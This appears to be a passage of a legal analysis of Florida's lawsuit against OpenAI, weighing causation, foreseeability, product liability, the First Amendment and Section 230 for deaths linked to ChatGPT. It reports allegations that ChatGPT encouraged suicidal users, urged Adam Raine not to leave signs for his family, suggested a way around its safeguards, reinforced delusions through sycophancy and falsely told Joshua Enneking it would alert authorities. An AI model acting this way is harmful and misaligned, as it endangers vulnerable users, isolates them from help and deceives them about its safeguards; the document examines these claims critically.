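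Some research has found that chatbots help people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who used a companion chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session, and on most days they were less lonely than a control group. A review of trials with adolescents and young adults, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, found small to moderate reductions in depression, anxiety and stress. OpenAI can't rely much on these results, because they come largely from apps built for companionship or mental health. Florida has the same problem when it uses studies of companion apps to show harm.

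ChatGPT's more obvious benefits are practical, such as help with writing, programming and learning. They are hard to measure, so it is difficult to prove that ChatGPT does more harm than good overall.

Florida could ask more narrowly what users would lose if OpenAI changed a particular feature. They would lose very little if ChatGPT flattered them less, and its answers might become more useful. The case for changing memory is less clear, since memory saves people from repeating themselves. Strict age checks would be a real burden on adults, who might have to show identification to use a service they now use freely, but could also greatly benefit children.

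Some people can avoid the harm more easily than others. Florida says OpenAI makes no effort to tell the public about the dangers, but ChatGPT has long displayed a notice that it can make mistakes. An adult who sees that notice can check a news story or a tax rule elsewhere. The notice is much less useful to a 13-year-old asking about self-harm, who may be endangered by a correct answer.

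## Did ChatGPT cause the killings and suicides named in the complaint?

By early December 2026, no court had found that ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. The argument for causation is strongest where the chatbot allegedly encouraged a suicidal user. It is weaker where ChatGPT answered factual questions from someone planning a crime, and the two attacks that Florida alleges took place in the state mainly involve factual answers.

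Florida can win some counts, such as deception, without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. The negligence and product liability counts require proof that the defendants caused harm. But under Florida's Wrongful Death Act, the claim for a death belongs to the dead person's estate, not the attorney general, so the state uses the killings and suicides mainly as evidence that ChatGPT is dangerous.

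### The eleven incidents

In paragraphs 67 and 87 to 101 of the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office describes eleven incidents of death or violence. The table groups them by what ChatGPT allegedly did.

| Incident | Place | ChatGPT's alleged role | Source Florida cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida State University (FSU) shooting, 2025 | Florida | Answered factual questions | Lawsuit by a victim's widow |
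| Killing of two University of South Florida (USF) students, 2026 | Florida | Answered factual questions | None |
| Las Vegas hotel explosion, 2025 | Nevada | Answered factual questions | None |
| Death of Darron Lee's girlfriend, 2026 | Tennessee | Answered a question about her wounds | News report of a court hearing |
| Sam Nelson's death, 2025 | Outside Florida | Gave unsafe drug advice and encouraged riskier use | News report of his parents' lawsuit |
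| Adam Raine's suicide, 2025 | California | Encouraged him and gave practical information | His parents' lawsuit |
| Joshua Enneking's suicide, 2025 | Florida, though the complaint doesn't say so | Encouraged him and gave practical information | His family's lawsuit |
| Zane Shamblin's suicide, 2025 | Texas | Encouraged him | News report |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother and himself, 2025 | Connecticut | Reinforced a delusion | None |
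| Samuel Whittemore's killing of his wife, 2026 | Maine | Reinforced a delusion | None |
| Tumbler Ridge school shooting, 2026 | British Columbia | Not stated | None |

No jury has tested the families' claims. Florida also quotes ChatGPT recommending a rifle to a Mother Jones journalist who was simulating a plan and had mentioned school shootings. The complaint makes clear that this was a journalist's simulation only through the title of an article in a footnote.

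Timing weakens two of the examples. Lee, a former football player, allegedly asked ChatGPT whether his girlfriend's wounds could look accidental, but an answer he received after she was injured can't have caused her injuries. In the USF case, Florida alleges that Hisham Abugharbieh used ChatGPT to plot the deaths of Nahida Bristy and Zamil Limon, but the topics it lists are disposing of bodies and avoiding detection. Answers on those topics might make someone more willing to kill if they came beforehand, but Florida doesn't say when he asked.

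### The Florida State University shooting

Florida's account of the April 2025 shooting relies on a suit by Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of the two men killed. Chabba's family alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, messaged ChatGPT thousands of times before the attack, as Gold reported in *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit* (2026). Ikner has pleaded not guilty.

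Ikner and ChatGPT allegedly discussed guns, earlier shootings, the number of victims that would attract national news coverage, and the times when the student union was busy. He also asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at FSU. None of the replies that Florida quotes urges him to attack anyone. Joshi goes further than the state, alleging that ChatGPT fed Ikner's delusions and made him feel supported, but she acknowledges that it advised him to see a therapist and twice gave him details of a suicide hotline.

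Florida says that minutes before the attack, ChatGPT explained how to operate the handgun that killed both men. But Joshi says the exchange just before the attack was about a shotgun, which then failed to fire. If she is right, the last-minute advice contributed to neither death. Florida also quotes only part of ChatGPT's answer about the student union. It leaves out the weekday period ChatGPT named, which included the time of the attack and would help Florida's case.

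OpenAI denied any wrongdoing, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. The company says ChatGPT gave "factual responses to questions", using information widely available from public sources, and didn't encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity. Engadget reported that OpenAI has also called ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes.

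OpenAI has also argued in court that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026). In October, it asked a federal judge to dismiss three suits over the shooting, relying partly on its argument about factual information (Field, 2026).

According to WGCU, Uthmeier objects that ChatGPT helps users "even if they are pursuing violence" and wants OpenAI to alert the police about them. Under Florida law, an accomplice must intend the crime to happen, so his remark that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person assumes too much. A librarian who answered the same questions without knowing their purpose would not be guilty.

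The families focus on the conversations as a whole. Joshi argues that Ikner's questions together revealed a plan, even if a student might have an innocent reason to ask when a building is busy. Her suit blames a design that accepted Ikner's framing and asked follow-up questions to keep him engaged. She has also said that OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before.

### Adam Raine

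Adam Raine died in California in April 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him practical information about suicide and helped him write a note. They also allege that, hours before he died, it told him he wanted to die because he was tired of being strong, not because he was weak.

One exchange is especially important for causation because, if reported accurately, it shows ChatGPT discouraging Adam from giving his family a chance to intervene. Adam reportedly wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to and suggested that their conversation should be the first place where anyone really saw him.

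OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged Adam to seek help and that he got around its safeguards, according to Shafaq News' *Chatbot suicide suit*. The company also pointed to his history of depression and filed chat transcripts under seal, so the public has seen mostly the messages his parents chose to quote. Florida claims ChatGPT "never refused to participate" in these discussions, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account.

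The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to act. Adam's parents also say ChatGPT itself suggested a way around its safeguards. A jury would need the full transcripts to judge how often ChatGPT offered help and whether it kept doing so near the end.

### Would the deaths have happened anyway?

To prove causation, a plaintiff must first show cause in fact, which means that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing. The Florida Supreme Court held in Gooding v. University Hospital (1984) that the plaintiff must show this is more likely than not. If jurors thought better safeguards had only a 40% chance of preventing a death, they would have to reject the claim.

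A defendant's wrongdoing doesn't have to be the only cause of a harm, so prosecutors can seek the death penalty against Ikner while the attorney general blames OpenAI for the same shooting.

Jurors would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had taken proper care. If ChatGPT had refused to answer Ikner's questions, he could probably have found most of the information with a search engine. He already had access to his stepmother's guns, and he knew the campus because he studied there. FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* says it remains unclear how much the answers influenced him, if at all.

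Madison Askins, who was injured by the gunfire, alleges in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. Proving this would satisfy the test, but little public evidence supports such a strong claim. She would have a better chance of showing that ChatGPT's answers gave him confidence he otherwise lacked, for example through messages in which he hesitated and then changed his mind after a reply.

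The victims can also argue that OpenAI should have noticed the pattern in Ikner's messages and called the police. If a human reviewer would have stopped the attack, it wouldn't matter that a search engine might have supplied the same information. But according to Joshi, Ikner's last questions about a shooting at FSU came on the day of the attack, which left little time for anyone to review them, contact the police and find him. His earlier messages left more time but gave less indication of what he intended.

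For Adam Raine, the question is whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had consistently refused to discuss his plans and urged him to tell his family. His parents can point to particular replies at moments when he seemed undecided, and their argument depends less on guessing what someone outside the conversation would have done. OpenAI can argue that his depression began before these conversations and that he might have died anyway. His depression wouldn't defeat the claim by itself, since the law protects vulnerable people too, but it makes it harder to show that different replies would have prevented his death.

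### Could OpenAI have foreseen the deaths?

In Florida, a company has a duty of care if its conduct creates a general zone of foreseeable risk (McCain v. Florida Power, 1992). Jurors then consider proximate cause, which requires the particular kind of injury to have been foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened.

OpenAI could foresee in general that some people would use ChatGPT to plan violence. In January 2025, three months before the FSU shooting, Las Vegas police announced that Matthew Livelsberger had used ChatGPT before blowing up a vehicle outside the Trump International Hotel. Florida includes that case without giving its date, although it may be the best evidence among the eleven incidents that OpenAI had a warning before the shooting.

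It is harder to show that OpenAI should have foreseen what Ikner would do. No public evidence shows that an employee read his messages before the shooting. Florida could argue that the company should have known because its software processed all of them, but it isn't settled whether that counts as knowledge. If it does, OpenAI could be responsible for recognising danger in an enormous number of private conversations, but otherwise a company could avoid knowing about threats by leaving every conversation to software.

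Askins argues that OpenAI had designed a system for this situation. She quotes the company's statement that when users plan to harm others, it sends their conversations to human reviewers, who may alert the police. But OpenAI published that statement in August 2025, four months after the shooting, so she would need internal documents to show what the system did in April.

Foreseeability is easier to establish in the Tumbler Ridge case. Gold reports that OpenAI's staff had flagged the shooter's account and that Sam Altman apologised in April 2026 for the company's failure to alert the authorities. Florida mentions neither fact in its short description of the shooting. It says that the shooter killed nine people, while Gold reports eight victims before the shooter's suicide. Proof that OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account would not show that it knew about Ikner's.

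Adam Raine's death was probably more foreseeable than the FSU shooting because he told ChatGPT directly about his suicidal thoughts. His parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If they can prove that, OpenAI will struggle to argue that nobody could have seen the risk, even if no employee read the messages.

### When does another person's choice break the chain?

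A defendant may avoid liability if someone else's later act was the legal cause of the harm. In Florida, however, the defendant can still be a legal cause if the later act was foreseeable, even if that act was a crime. In Kitchen v. K-Mart (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a drunk customer who then shot his former girlfriend.

The ruling helps the FSU victims, but the shop in that case supplied the weapon and its clerk dealt with the buyer face to face, whereas OpenAI supplied information to a user whose guns came from home. Courts have been much less willing to blame violence on information and entertainment. In James v. Meow Media (2002), a federal appeals court rejected claims that video games, a film and websites had led a teenager to carry out a school shooting in Kentucky. The court considered his reaction too unusual for the companies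 to foresee.

The companies in that case supplied the same material to everyone and learned nothing about the boy from it. ChatGPT responded to Ikner individually, and he allegedly told it about his loneliness, his mental health and his interest in mass shootings. This is the best answer to OpenAI's point about public information, because a library book can't detect that the same reader has asked about guns, notoriety and a particular building.

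Noticing a danger doesn't always create a duty to warn. In Boynton v. Burglass (1991), a Florida appeals court held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn the man his patient later killed, partly because violence is hard to predict. OpenAI can argue that a software company shouldn't owe strangers more than that psychiatrist did. The families can reply that they object to what ChatGPT told Ikner as well as to OpenAI's failure to warn anyone.

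Suicide raises a different problem because the victim makes the final choice. Judges have traditionally treated that choice as breaking the chain of causation, with exceptions for hospitals, jails and others responsible for the person's care. Florida's courts have become somewhat more open to such claims. In Chirillo v. Granicz (2016), the Florida Supreme Court let a family sue a doctor whose patient had killed herself at home, and left the jury to decide whether he could have foreseen her suicide.

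OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT is not a doctor, which would make it hard for Florida to claim that the company had a professional duty to prevent suicide. Florida would then have to rely on what ChatGPT actively did. State law helps a little, because deliberately assisting a suicide is manslaughter in Florida. Four of the California death suits use a similar state law to support their negligence claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). But it would be hard to show that a company acted deliberately when its software wrote the messages.

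A Florida case about another chatbot suggests that a claim that a chatbot encouraged a suicide can at least survive an early challenge. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. She alleged that its chatbot had told him to "come home" moments before he died. Judge Anne Conway allowed the wrongful death suit to proceed in May 2025, according to ABC News' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. At that stage, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

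Under these rules, a jury could therefore reach different results for Ikner and Adam Raine. It could decide that Ikner would have carried out the attack without ChatGPT's answers, and that OpenAI had no realistic way of knowing his plan. It could also find that ChatGPT pushed Adam towards suicide at moments when he might have asked for help, and that his messages made the danger obvious. The traditional rule that treats suicide as a person's own choice is still an obstacle to the claim over Adam's death, but the facts supporting that claim are much stronger than those in Ikner's case.

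Florida could make this argument using the death of Joshua Enneking, who was from the state. His family alleges that ChatGPT insulted him, gave him practical information, and said it would alert the authorities if he described a specific and imminent plan, but then failed to do so. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. If ChatGPT did tell Enneking it would alert the authorities, it misled him about its safeguards, and he may have relied on what it said. Florida would gain more by developing Enneking's case than by adding examples from other states.

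If ChatGPT strengthened a user's delusions, as its sycophancy might, the user's later act looks less like a free choice. Soelberg's family says that ChatGPT confirmed his false belief that his mother was spying on him. Each death still needs its own analysis. In an April 2026 ruling, Judge Richard Seeborg observed that ChatGPT did not necessarily cause the mother's death in the same way it allegedly caused Soelberg's, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He let the federal case over Soelberg's death continue alongside a state case over his mother's, without deciding causation in either.

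### Where the cases stand

A San Francisco court is handling 12 suits together, including the Raine, Shamblin and Enneking suits. They were still in progress at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026). OpenAI had asked for the amended FSU suits to be dismissed only days earlier, in November. The San Francisco cases could bring out full transcripts and internal records that Florida doesn't have.

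Ikner's criminal trial may reveal more about whether ChatGPT influenced him. WUWF's *The accused gunman in last year's FSU shooting* (2026) reports his lawyer's statement that the alleged conversations are part of the evidence the defence must review. The defence is still examining his mental state. WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* reports that the court has moved the trial from October 2026 to June 8, 2027. A conviction would not clear OpenAI, but evidence about when Ikner decided to attack could strengthen or weaken the argument that ChatGPT made a difference.

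## Is ChatGPT a product, and are its answers protected speech?

OpenAI has three defences that could each weaken several counts, but none is likely to end Florida's case. It can argue that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, that the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT writes, and that Section 230 shields it from liability as an online service.

By early December 2026, there was no public report that OpenAI had raised any of the three defences in this case, though it has used all of them elsewhere. Up to August, according to Tom's Hardware, the defendants had argued about which court should hear the suit and had reserved Altman's objection to being sued in Florida.

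| Defence | What would fall if it succeeded | Public nuisance (Count X) | Where OpenAI has raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is not a product | Counts VII and VIII | Survives | Federal suits over the FSU shooting |
| The First Amendment | Parts of Counts I, II, III and V to VIII that depend on what ChatGPT says | Survives in part | A federal suit over the FSU shooting |
| Section 230 | Much the same parts | Survives in part | The Raine family's suit in California |

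### How Florida pleads a defective product

Strict product liability applies only to products. The Florida Attorney General's Office simply asserts in paragraph 262 that ChatGPT is one. It then pleads both tests that Florida juries use to decide whether a design is defective.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its danger outweighs its benefits. In Aubin v. Union Carbide (2015), an asbestos case, the Florida Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectation test and refused to make plaintiffs prove that a safer design existed, though such evidence can help them.

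Florida says in paragraph 265 that ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to "proactively provide suggestions about self-harm or violence", or to cause addiction or cognitive decline in teenagers. The word "proactively" fits the allegation that ChatGPT offered to help Adam Raine with a suicide note, but it fits the FSU shooting poorly because the accused gunman asked the questions in that case.

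OpenAI might object that consumers have no settled expectations about something as complicated as a language model. A Florida appeals court accepted a similar objection in Cavanaugh v. Stryker (2020), but that case involved a surgical device that only medical staff used. Millions of ordinary people use ChatGPT, and they don't need to understand how it works to have a view on whether it should help a child write a suicide note.

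Florida's argument on risk and benefit starts strangely, with the defendants' own warnings that AI could lead to human extinction. Paragraph 268 says this danger outweighs any benefit. But that harm has not happened, and a jury in a product case would normally weigh the risk that caused the injury. Paragraph 269 is more useful to the state because it covers self-harm, violence, cognitive decline and addiction.

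The state also proposes alternative designs. Some would change the product, such as by removing the features that Florida blames for the harm. Others concern how OpenAI runs its business, such as listening to its scientists and keeping its safety teams. Better management might have led to a safer chatbot, but Florida would still have to describe that chatbot's design.

Count VIII, on failure to warn, covers both normal use and uses that OpenAI did not intend. Like Count VII, it alleges that ChatGPT was dangerous when it left the defendants' control. That phrase comes from cases about cars and machines, and it doesn't fit ChatGPT well because OpenAI still controls it. Florida could argue that a version leaves OpenAI's control when the public gets access to it, but the state would then have to identify which version caused which harm.

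### The argument that ChatGPT is a service

In its October motion in the FSU suits, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product, let alone a defective one, as Field reported.

Florida adopted strict product liability in West v. Caterpillar (1976), based on a section of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. That section gives examples of products, including a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. The later Restatement defines products as tangible goods, plus other things that people distribute and use in a sufficiently similar way. ChatGPT is not tangible, so whether it meets this definition depends on how closely its distribution and use resemble those of tangible goods.

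Courts have usually refused to treat information as a product. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms, ate poisonous ones, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable. In Cardozo v. True (1977), a reader became ill after tasting a poisonous plant while preparing a recipe. A Florida court similarly held that a bookshop does not guarantee the ideas in the books it sells.

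ChatGPT's answers also vary with each user and conversation, so a jury has no single item to inspect. Google made this point in a suit over a user's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

The state has given OpenAI some support for arguing that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. In paragraph 37 of the complaint, it says that chatbots provide "an online service", and its children's privacy count depends on that description. In its September motion for a temporary injunction, quoted by Perry, the state also wrote that the defendants "provide a service without fully knowing how it works". These passages are awkward for the state but don't defeat its argument that ChatGPT is a product, because a company can supply a product and a service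 together.

The mushroom case also leaves Florida some room to argue that ChatGPT is a product. The judges distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. They suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. ChatGPT resembles a reference book when it answers a question about mushrooms, but its memory settings and age checks are harder to see as ideas in a book.

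### What Garcia v. Character Technologies decided

The closest ruling on Florida law is the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). Judge Anne Conway issued it in Orlando that May, in Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell. He had become attached to a chatbot on Character A.I., an app where users talk to artificial characters.

Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it. She treated four of Garcia's complaints as being about design: the missing age checks, the lack of ways to report a problem, the characters' human mannerisms and the inability to filter out indecent content. She described Garcia's complaints about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as allegations about content.

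Conway relied partly on Brookes v. Lyft (2022), a Florida trial court decision. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who claimed the company's app had distracted the driver. The state judge ruled that the app was a product because the claim was about a defect in the software, not about any idea it conveyed. Conway also noted that the Florida Supreme Court had extended strict liability in 1976 to protect injured bystanders and in 1994 to cover companies that lease out goods. In doing so, it had considered the purpose of the rule and what other states had done.

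The Lyft case is easier than one about a chatbot because a screen can distract a driver whatever it shows, while most of the harm that Garcia and Florida allege came from words. Conway dealt with this difference by reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Taken literally, that reasoning goes too far. Every answer a chatbot gives depends on its design, so no claim would count as being about content.

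In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2025), law professor Eric Goldman criticized the ruling. He thought the heartbreaking facts and the new technology had confused the judge. He also objected to her decision that Google could be liable as a component maker. He read that decision to mean that any company that lets others build on its model might be strictly liable for what they build, which would push AI companies to stop sharing their models. That objection matters less in Florida's case because OpenAI made both the model and the chatbot.

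A better way to apply Conway's distinction is to ask whether OpenAI could fix the alleged defect without deciding which ideas ChatGPT may express. It could check ages, turn memory off by default or alert a parent without making that decision. Having ChatGPT refuse to say when a student union is busy is plainly a decision about content. Reducing sycophancy falls between the two, because it changes what ChatGPT says, but on every subject and without favouring any opinion.

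Conway ruled before either side had presented evidence, so she did not decide that the app was defective. In July 2025, she refused to let the companies appeal those questions early (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). The settlement then ruled out an appeal after trial. A federal judge's reading of Florida law does not bind the state judge in Highlands County, who may still find it persuasive because there is so little other authority.

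### Rulings since Garcia

Later cases have not settled the question. In March 2026, a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. But the judge would not extend product liability to the platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

The 12 California suits against OpenAI share the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), but that title is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. The April 2026 ruling in the Soelberg case didn't settle the question either. That suit includes a strict liability claim, but the judge was deciding only whether to pause the suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

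If the Highlands County judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product, Florida will lose Counts VII and VIII and little else. FDUTPA covers any "good or service". Negligence law also applies to services, and the plaintiff in K.G.M. won on negligence alone. Conway let Garcia's negligence claim go ahead after finding that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care.

The nuisance count would survive too, because the common-law definition of nuisance does not require a product. Florida would lose two of the nine counts it uses to show that the defendants' conduct was unlawful, but it could still rely on deception, negligence and the failure to warn.

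### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

The First Amendment limits what a government can do about speech, and a court judgment that punishes someone for speaking counts as government action. The Supreme Court established this for private libel suits in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964). Government action is even clearer in Florida's case because the state itself is seeking penalties and court orders.

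In October 2026, the widow of one of the FSU victims told a federal court that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment as a defense (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI would probably raise the First Amendment against the state too, and it would then have to explain whose speech is at stake.

The chatbot has no rights of its own, as Conway said in a footnote in Garcia. She cited a 1983 Eleventh Circuit case about a talking cat whose owners charged people to hear him. The judges in that case had observed that a cat is not a person protected by the Bill of Rights.

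OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's answers are the company's own speech because it trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a document it publishes on how they should behave. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that this might change if a company handed those choices to an AI model, because a person might no longer be choosing the message. In Garcia, Conway thought Character A.I. looked more like Barrett's example. The Model Spec gives OpenAI a better reply than the companies offered in that case, though Florida can quote AI leaders who say they don't fully understand how their systems work.

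The strongest argument is probably that users have a right to receive information, whether or not the speaker has rights. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert this right for its users. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers.

But Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. She wrote that the companies had compared their app to video games and social media without explaining how it was similar. The Supreme Court protects games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. OpenAI should find it easier to show that an answer about history or medicine communicates ideas. Lyrissa Barnett Lidsky, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Florida, told ABC News that the order made the case a potential test of broader questions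 about AI.

FIRE, a free speech group, thought the issue important enough for an immediate appeal, which it supported in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Its main worry, explained in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, is that if companies have to pay whenever advice leads to harm, they will stop their chatbots from giving useful advice on subjects such as cleaning chemicals or a leaking roof. But FIRE accepts that a chatbot can be a search engine, a companion or an agent that acts in the world, and that the First Amendment may apply differently to each.

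That distinction is sensible, and it suggests that a court should not treat everything ChatGPT does the same way. Many of its answers convey facts and opinions that people plainly have a right to read, but saving a child's personal details is much harder to describe as speech.

### Regulating content and regulating design

Courts apply their toughest test, strict scrutiny, to rules that target speech because of its content. The government must then show that the rule serves a compelling interest by the narrowest reasonable means. Rules that don't depend on content face an easier test.

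Florida's complaint challenges both ChatGPT's content and its design. The allegation that it makes "tips on eating disorders, self-harm, and mass murder" readily available concerns content. The allegations about missing age checks, inadequate testing and features that promote compulsive use concern design. If a court ruled that ChatGPT's answers were protected speech, the content allegations would be much harder to sustain, but most of the design allegations could continue.

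An earlier Florida case about media content is a discouraging precedent for the state. In Zamora v. CBS (1979), a teenager and his parents sued three television networks after he was convicted of murdering his elderly neighbour. They claimed that years of violent programmes had addicted him to violence. A federal judge in Miami dismissed the case, partly because liability would have restricted what broadcasters could show and the public could watch.

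The First Amendment doesn't protect all dangerous speech. In Rice v. Paladin (1997), a federal appeals court let murder victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals. Florida has no comparable evidence that OpenAI intended to help the FSU shooter.

It is less clear whether speech that encourages suicide is protected. A Minnesota man posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves. In State v. Melchert-Dinkel (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could not punish him for "encouraging" or "advising" suicide, but that it could punish speech that directly assisted a suicide. Under that standard, which doesn't bind Florida's courts, Florida would find it easier to attack detailed practical help for a particular person than a sympathetic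 remark about wanting to die.

Age restrictions might survive more easily. In November 2025, the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce a law that keeps children under 14 off some social media platforms while a challenge continued. The judges thought the law probably did not depend on content, because it covers platforms with addictive features such as endless scrolling. The state can use that reasoning to defend an order about ChatGPT's age checks or the suggestions that keep a conversation going.

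The state's September request goes further, seeking to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors at all, Perry reported. That would deny a 17-year-old help with chemistry as well as conversations about self-harm. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. A general-purpose chatbot contains far more ordinary, valuable speech than a violent game.

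Two older Supreme Court cases show how the First Amendment could affect the nuisance count. In Near v. Minnesota (1931), officials had used a nuisance law to shut down a scandalous newspaper, and the Court held that they could not suppress future issues this way. In Arcara v. Cloud Books (1986), the Court allowed New York to use a nuisance law to close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, which had nothing to do with the books.

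Florida should therefore be able to keep a nuisance claim based on how OpenAI tests ChatGPT, markets it and checks users' ages. A claim that ChatGPT is a nuisance because of the information it gives adults would be much more like the newspaper case. Count X includes both kinds of accusation, so a judge could narrow it without dismissing it.

### Why the advertising claims are safer

OpenAI's advertisements are clearly its own speech, but the First Amendment does not protect commercial speech that is misleading, under Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission (1980). Florida can therefore punish false advertising claims about a chatbot, as it can for any other product.

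This makes Count III (deceptive practices) and Count IX (fraud) the least exposed to a First Amendment defence. Florida quotes OpenAI as saying that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". That is a fairly specific claim to parents about a product, and evidence can show whether it was true. The state also complains that advertisements about farming, health and car repairs did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

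Some of the other statements are weaker. Altman described GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which a judge might see as ordinary sales talk that no reasonable buyer takes literally. OpenAI's statement that safety is core to its mission is also hard to prove false. And when Altman discusses the future of AI in an interview, he may be taking part in public debate rather than advertising, so the First Amendment could protect him fully.

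In Count III, Florida alleges that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language falsely suggests that it has human characteristics. Conway treated human mannerisms as a design choice in Garcia, but an order to stop using particular words would still regulate the wording of ChatGPT's answers. Florida could more easily defend a request for a clear notice that the user is talking to a machine.

Under Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), governments can usually require businesses to disclose accurate, uncontroversial facts. A notice that ChatGPT can be wrong would easily qualify, but a warning that it causes cognitive decline probably would not, because the research Florida cites is too weak to make that claim uncontroversial.

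### Does Section 230 cover text that ChatGPT writes?

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 to protect websites from liability for what their users post. A company is immune if it meets three conditions:

1. It provides an interactive computer service.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Another person or company provided that information.

ChatGPT probably meets the first condition, and claims about harmful answers may well meet the second. The third is harder for OpenAI because ChatGPT writes its own answers, and the statute treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information as one of its providers. According to *Wrongful Death Lawsuit Accuses ChatGPT Of Helping Plan FSU Mass Shooting* (Wood, 2026), the widow in the FSU case made this argument in her complaint, describing OpenAI as an active developer of ChatGPT's content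 rather than a passive publisher.

OpenAI can reply that its models learned from text other people wrote and that users' prompts shape every answer. This argument is strongest when ChatGPT searches the web and quotes a page word for word, since someone else provided that passage. It is weak when ChatGPT composes a new suicide note, because the user only asked for the note and did not write it.

No appeals court has settled whether Section 230 covers generative AI, but there are signs that OpenAI would struggle to use it as a defence. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect content generated by AI. The two members of Congress who wrote the law have said the same, though courts give little weight to what legislators say long after a vote. OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defences when it answered the Raine family's suit in November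 2025, but did not rely on it when it defeated the Georgia radio host's defamation suit earlier that year.

If OpenAI could meet the third condition, Florida precedent would favour it. In Doe v. America Online (2001), a mother sued the company because a man had used its chat rooms to sell sexual images of her 11-year-old son. She alleged that the company had received complaints about him and done nothing. The Florida Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Section 230 barred her negligence claims even if the company had been warned.

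That ruling is broad, and it binds the judge in Highlands County. Under it, Florida could not get around the immunity by proving that OpenAI knew about the danger. A Florida appeals court later held, in Medytox Solutions v. Investorshub.com (2014), that Section 230 can block requests for injunctions as well as damages. Congress also made no exception for civil suits by a state. But in the America Online case, the man in the chat rooms had supplied the offending material, so the ruling doesn't help OpenAI show that someone else supplied ChatGPT's answers.

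OpenAI's defences also conflict. Claiming ChatGPT's answers as its own protected expression makes it harder for the company to argue that another person provided them. OpenAI could avoid this conflict by relying on users' right to receive information, which doesn't require it to claim authorship.

Section 230 may not bar claims about design, even against ordinary social media companies. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively ruled that the law did not protect TikTok from the state's claims that its algorithms keep children scrolling, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). The federal judge in the school districts' litigation ruled less favorably for the plaintiffs on that point. Florida is in a better position than California or the school districts because ChatGPT's suggestions to continue a conversation don't promote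 anyone else's posts.

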